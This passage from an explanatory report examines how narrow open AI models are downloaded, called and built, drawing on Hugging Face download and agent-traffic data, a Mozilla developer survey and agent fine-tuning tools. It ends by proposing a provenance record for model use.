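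All three problems affect the real figures. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, so many are probably unused. Automated downloads also inflate the counts for some old models. Longpre and colleagues give the example of OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses but that vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads for its own tests. According to TNW, Hugging Face's download figures leave out private deployments, use through paid interfaces and copies on other sites.

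To correct for automatic downloads, Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day, which would still leave all 365 in the example. For some analyses, they also count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. This removes much of the automatic traffic, but it also removes current downloads of a detector that a company still relies on after three years, so the filter is poorly suited to studying whether narrow models last.

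Other evidence on how long models last is mixed. Hugging Face's spring report cites research showing that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, though people may keep running a model long after they stop discussing it. The median size of downloaded models rose only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025, so demand for small models seems to have held up even as much larger ones appeared.

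### Who calls the models?

@IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) covers Mozilla's July 2026 report on open AI models, which included a survey of more than 950 developers. Of the developers adding AI features to applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Among teams using open models, 51% had put them into production, compared with 63% of teams using closed ones.

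These figures don't show how many developers use narrow models, since some open models, such as DeepSeek's and Kimi's, are general. They also don't show what calls the models in production. @IT mentions that the payments company Stripe handles 50 million calls a day with open models on its own servers, but not whether those calls come from fixed programs or agents.

In the survey, continuing maintenance and updates was one of the three problems that most separated developers who had stopped using open models from those who still used them, with a gap of 10 percentage points. If agents could take over that work, more companies might keep open models running.

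Hugging Face also publishes data on coding agents that use its site. Since April 2026, requests through its Python library have carried a label naming the agent that made them, if the software detects one. The table shows each agent's percentage of these labelled requests.

| Agent | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67.8 | 6.4 | 23.9 |
| Codex | 10.4 | 14.1 | 19.8 |
| Cursor's command-line agent | 9.0 | 15.4 | 10.2 |
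| Unidentified | 4.5 | 59.8 | 37.7 |

Hugging Face warns that the April figures reflect the introduction of the label, so comparisons should start in May. Even after that, Claude Code's share nearly quadrupled in a month while the unidentified share fell by 22 percentage points. This may be mostly because the software got better at recognising agents.

The data show that agents use Hugging Face heavily, with tens of millions of requests by July. But the company publishes only each agent's share of agent traffic, so outsiders can't calculate agents' share of all traffic. The figures also don't separate searches, downloads, uploads and the starts of training jobs. Hugging Face can't see what runs a model once someone has downloaded it.

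### Who builds them?

Agents can train and publish models. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (Hugging Face, December 2025) introduced a package of instructions and scripts for this. With it, Claude Code can choose a processor that suits the model's size, decide whether to train all the weights or only an adapter, submit the job to rented processors, monitor it and upload the trained model.

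Anthropic's *Hugging Face Skills* page lists 34,575 installations of the plugin that contains these tools. This number doesn't measure how many models agents have trained with it, because the plugin also searches for models, manages datasets and does other jobs, and someone who installs it may train many models or none.

Laufer and colleagues had already found 1.86 million models by August 2025, four months before Hugging Face released the tool. If few of those models have disappeared since, they make up about three-fifths of the current total, so most published models can't have come from the tool. Agents that wrote their own training scripts may have produced some of the earlier models, though such agents were less capable then.

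The Qwen family also grew without a surge, gaining a fairly steady 180 to 210 derivatives a day during the first seven months of 2026. If agents had added many models on top of what people were already publishing, the rate should have risen. But agents may have done work that people would otherwise have done, which would leave the rate unchanged.

The models' documentation doesn't show whether an engineer or an agent built them. About 30% of derivatives have a description containing a phrase such as "automatically generated", which Laufer and colleagues attribute to software packages that write the description after training. The same package would produce the same text for either builder.

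### What a better record would contain

No public dataset appears to separate models that people, fixed programs and general agents build or call. A useful one would record, for each model:

- who asked for it, who wrote and ran the training code, and who approved its use;
- its parent, and any larger model that wrote its training examples;
- who has repaired or retrained it since, and who noticed the need;
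- what called it each time it ran, and where the request began.

The last entry needs two parts because calls often pass through several programs. Suppose a fixed script runs the bearing detectors every hour and saves their alarms in a database. In the morning, a manager asks a general agent which pumps need attention, and the agent reads the database. A log that recorded only the direct caller would include the script but omit the agent that used the results on the manager's behalf.

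Hugging Face could publish part of this record now. It already labels many requests from agents, so it could report how many new models were uploaded through those requests and how many of those models other users later downloaded. The counts would be minimums, because agents can also upload models without the Python library. A labelled upload also doesn't prove that the agent trained the model.

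Learning about private models would require the companies' cooperation. Researchers could ask a random sample of companies to pick a few hundred runs of their production models and trace each run back to the original request and to whoever last changed the model. Sampling runs would give more weight to models that run more often, so researchers would also need a sample of models to cover those that companies rarely use.
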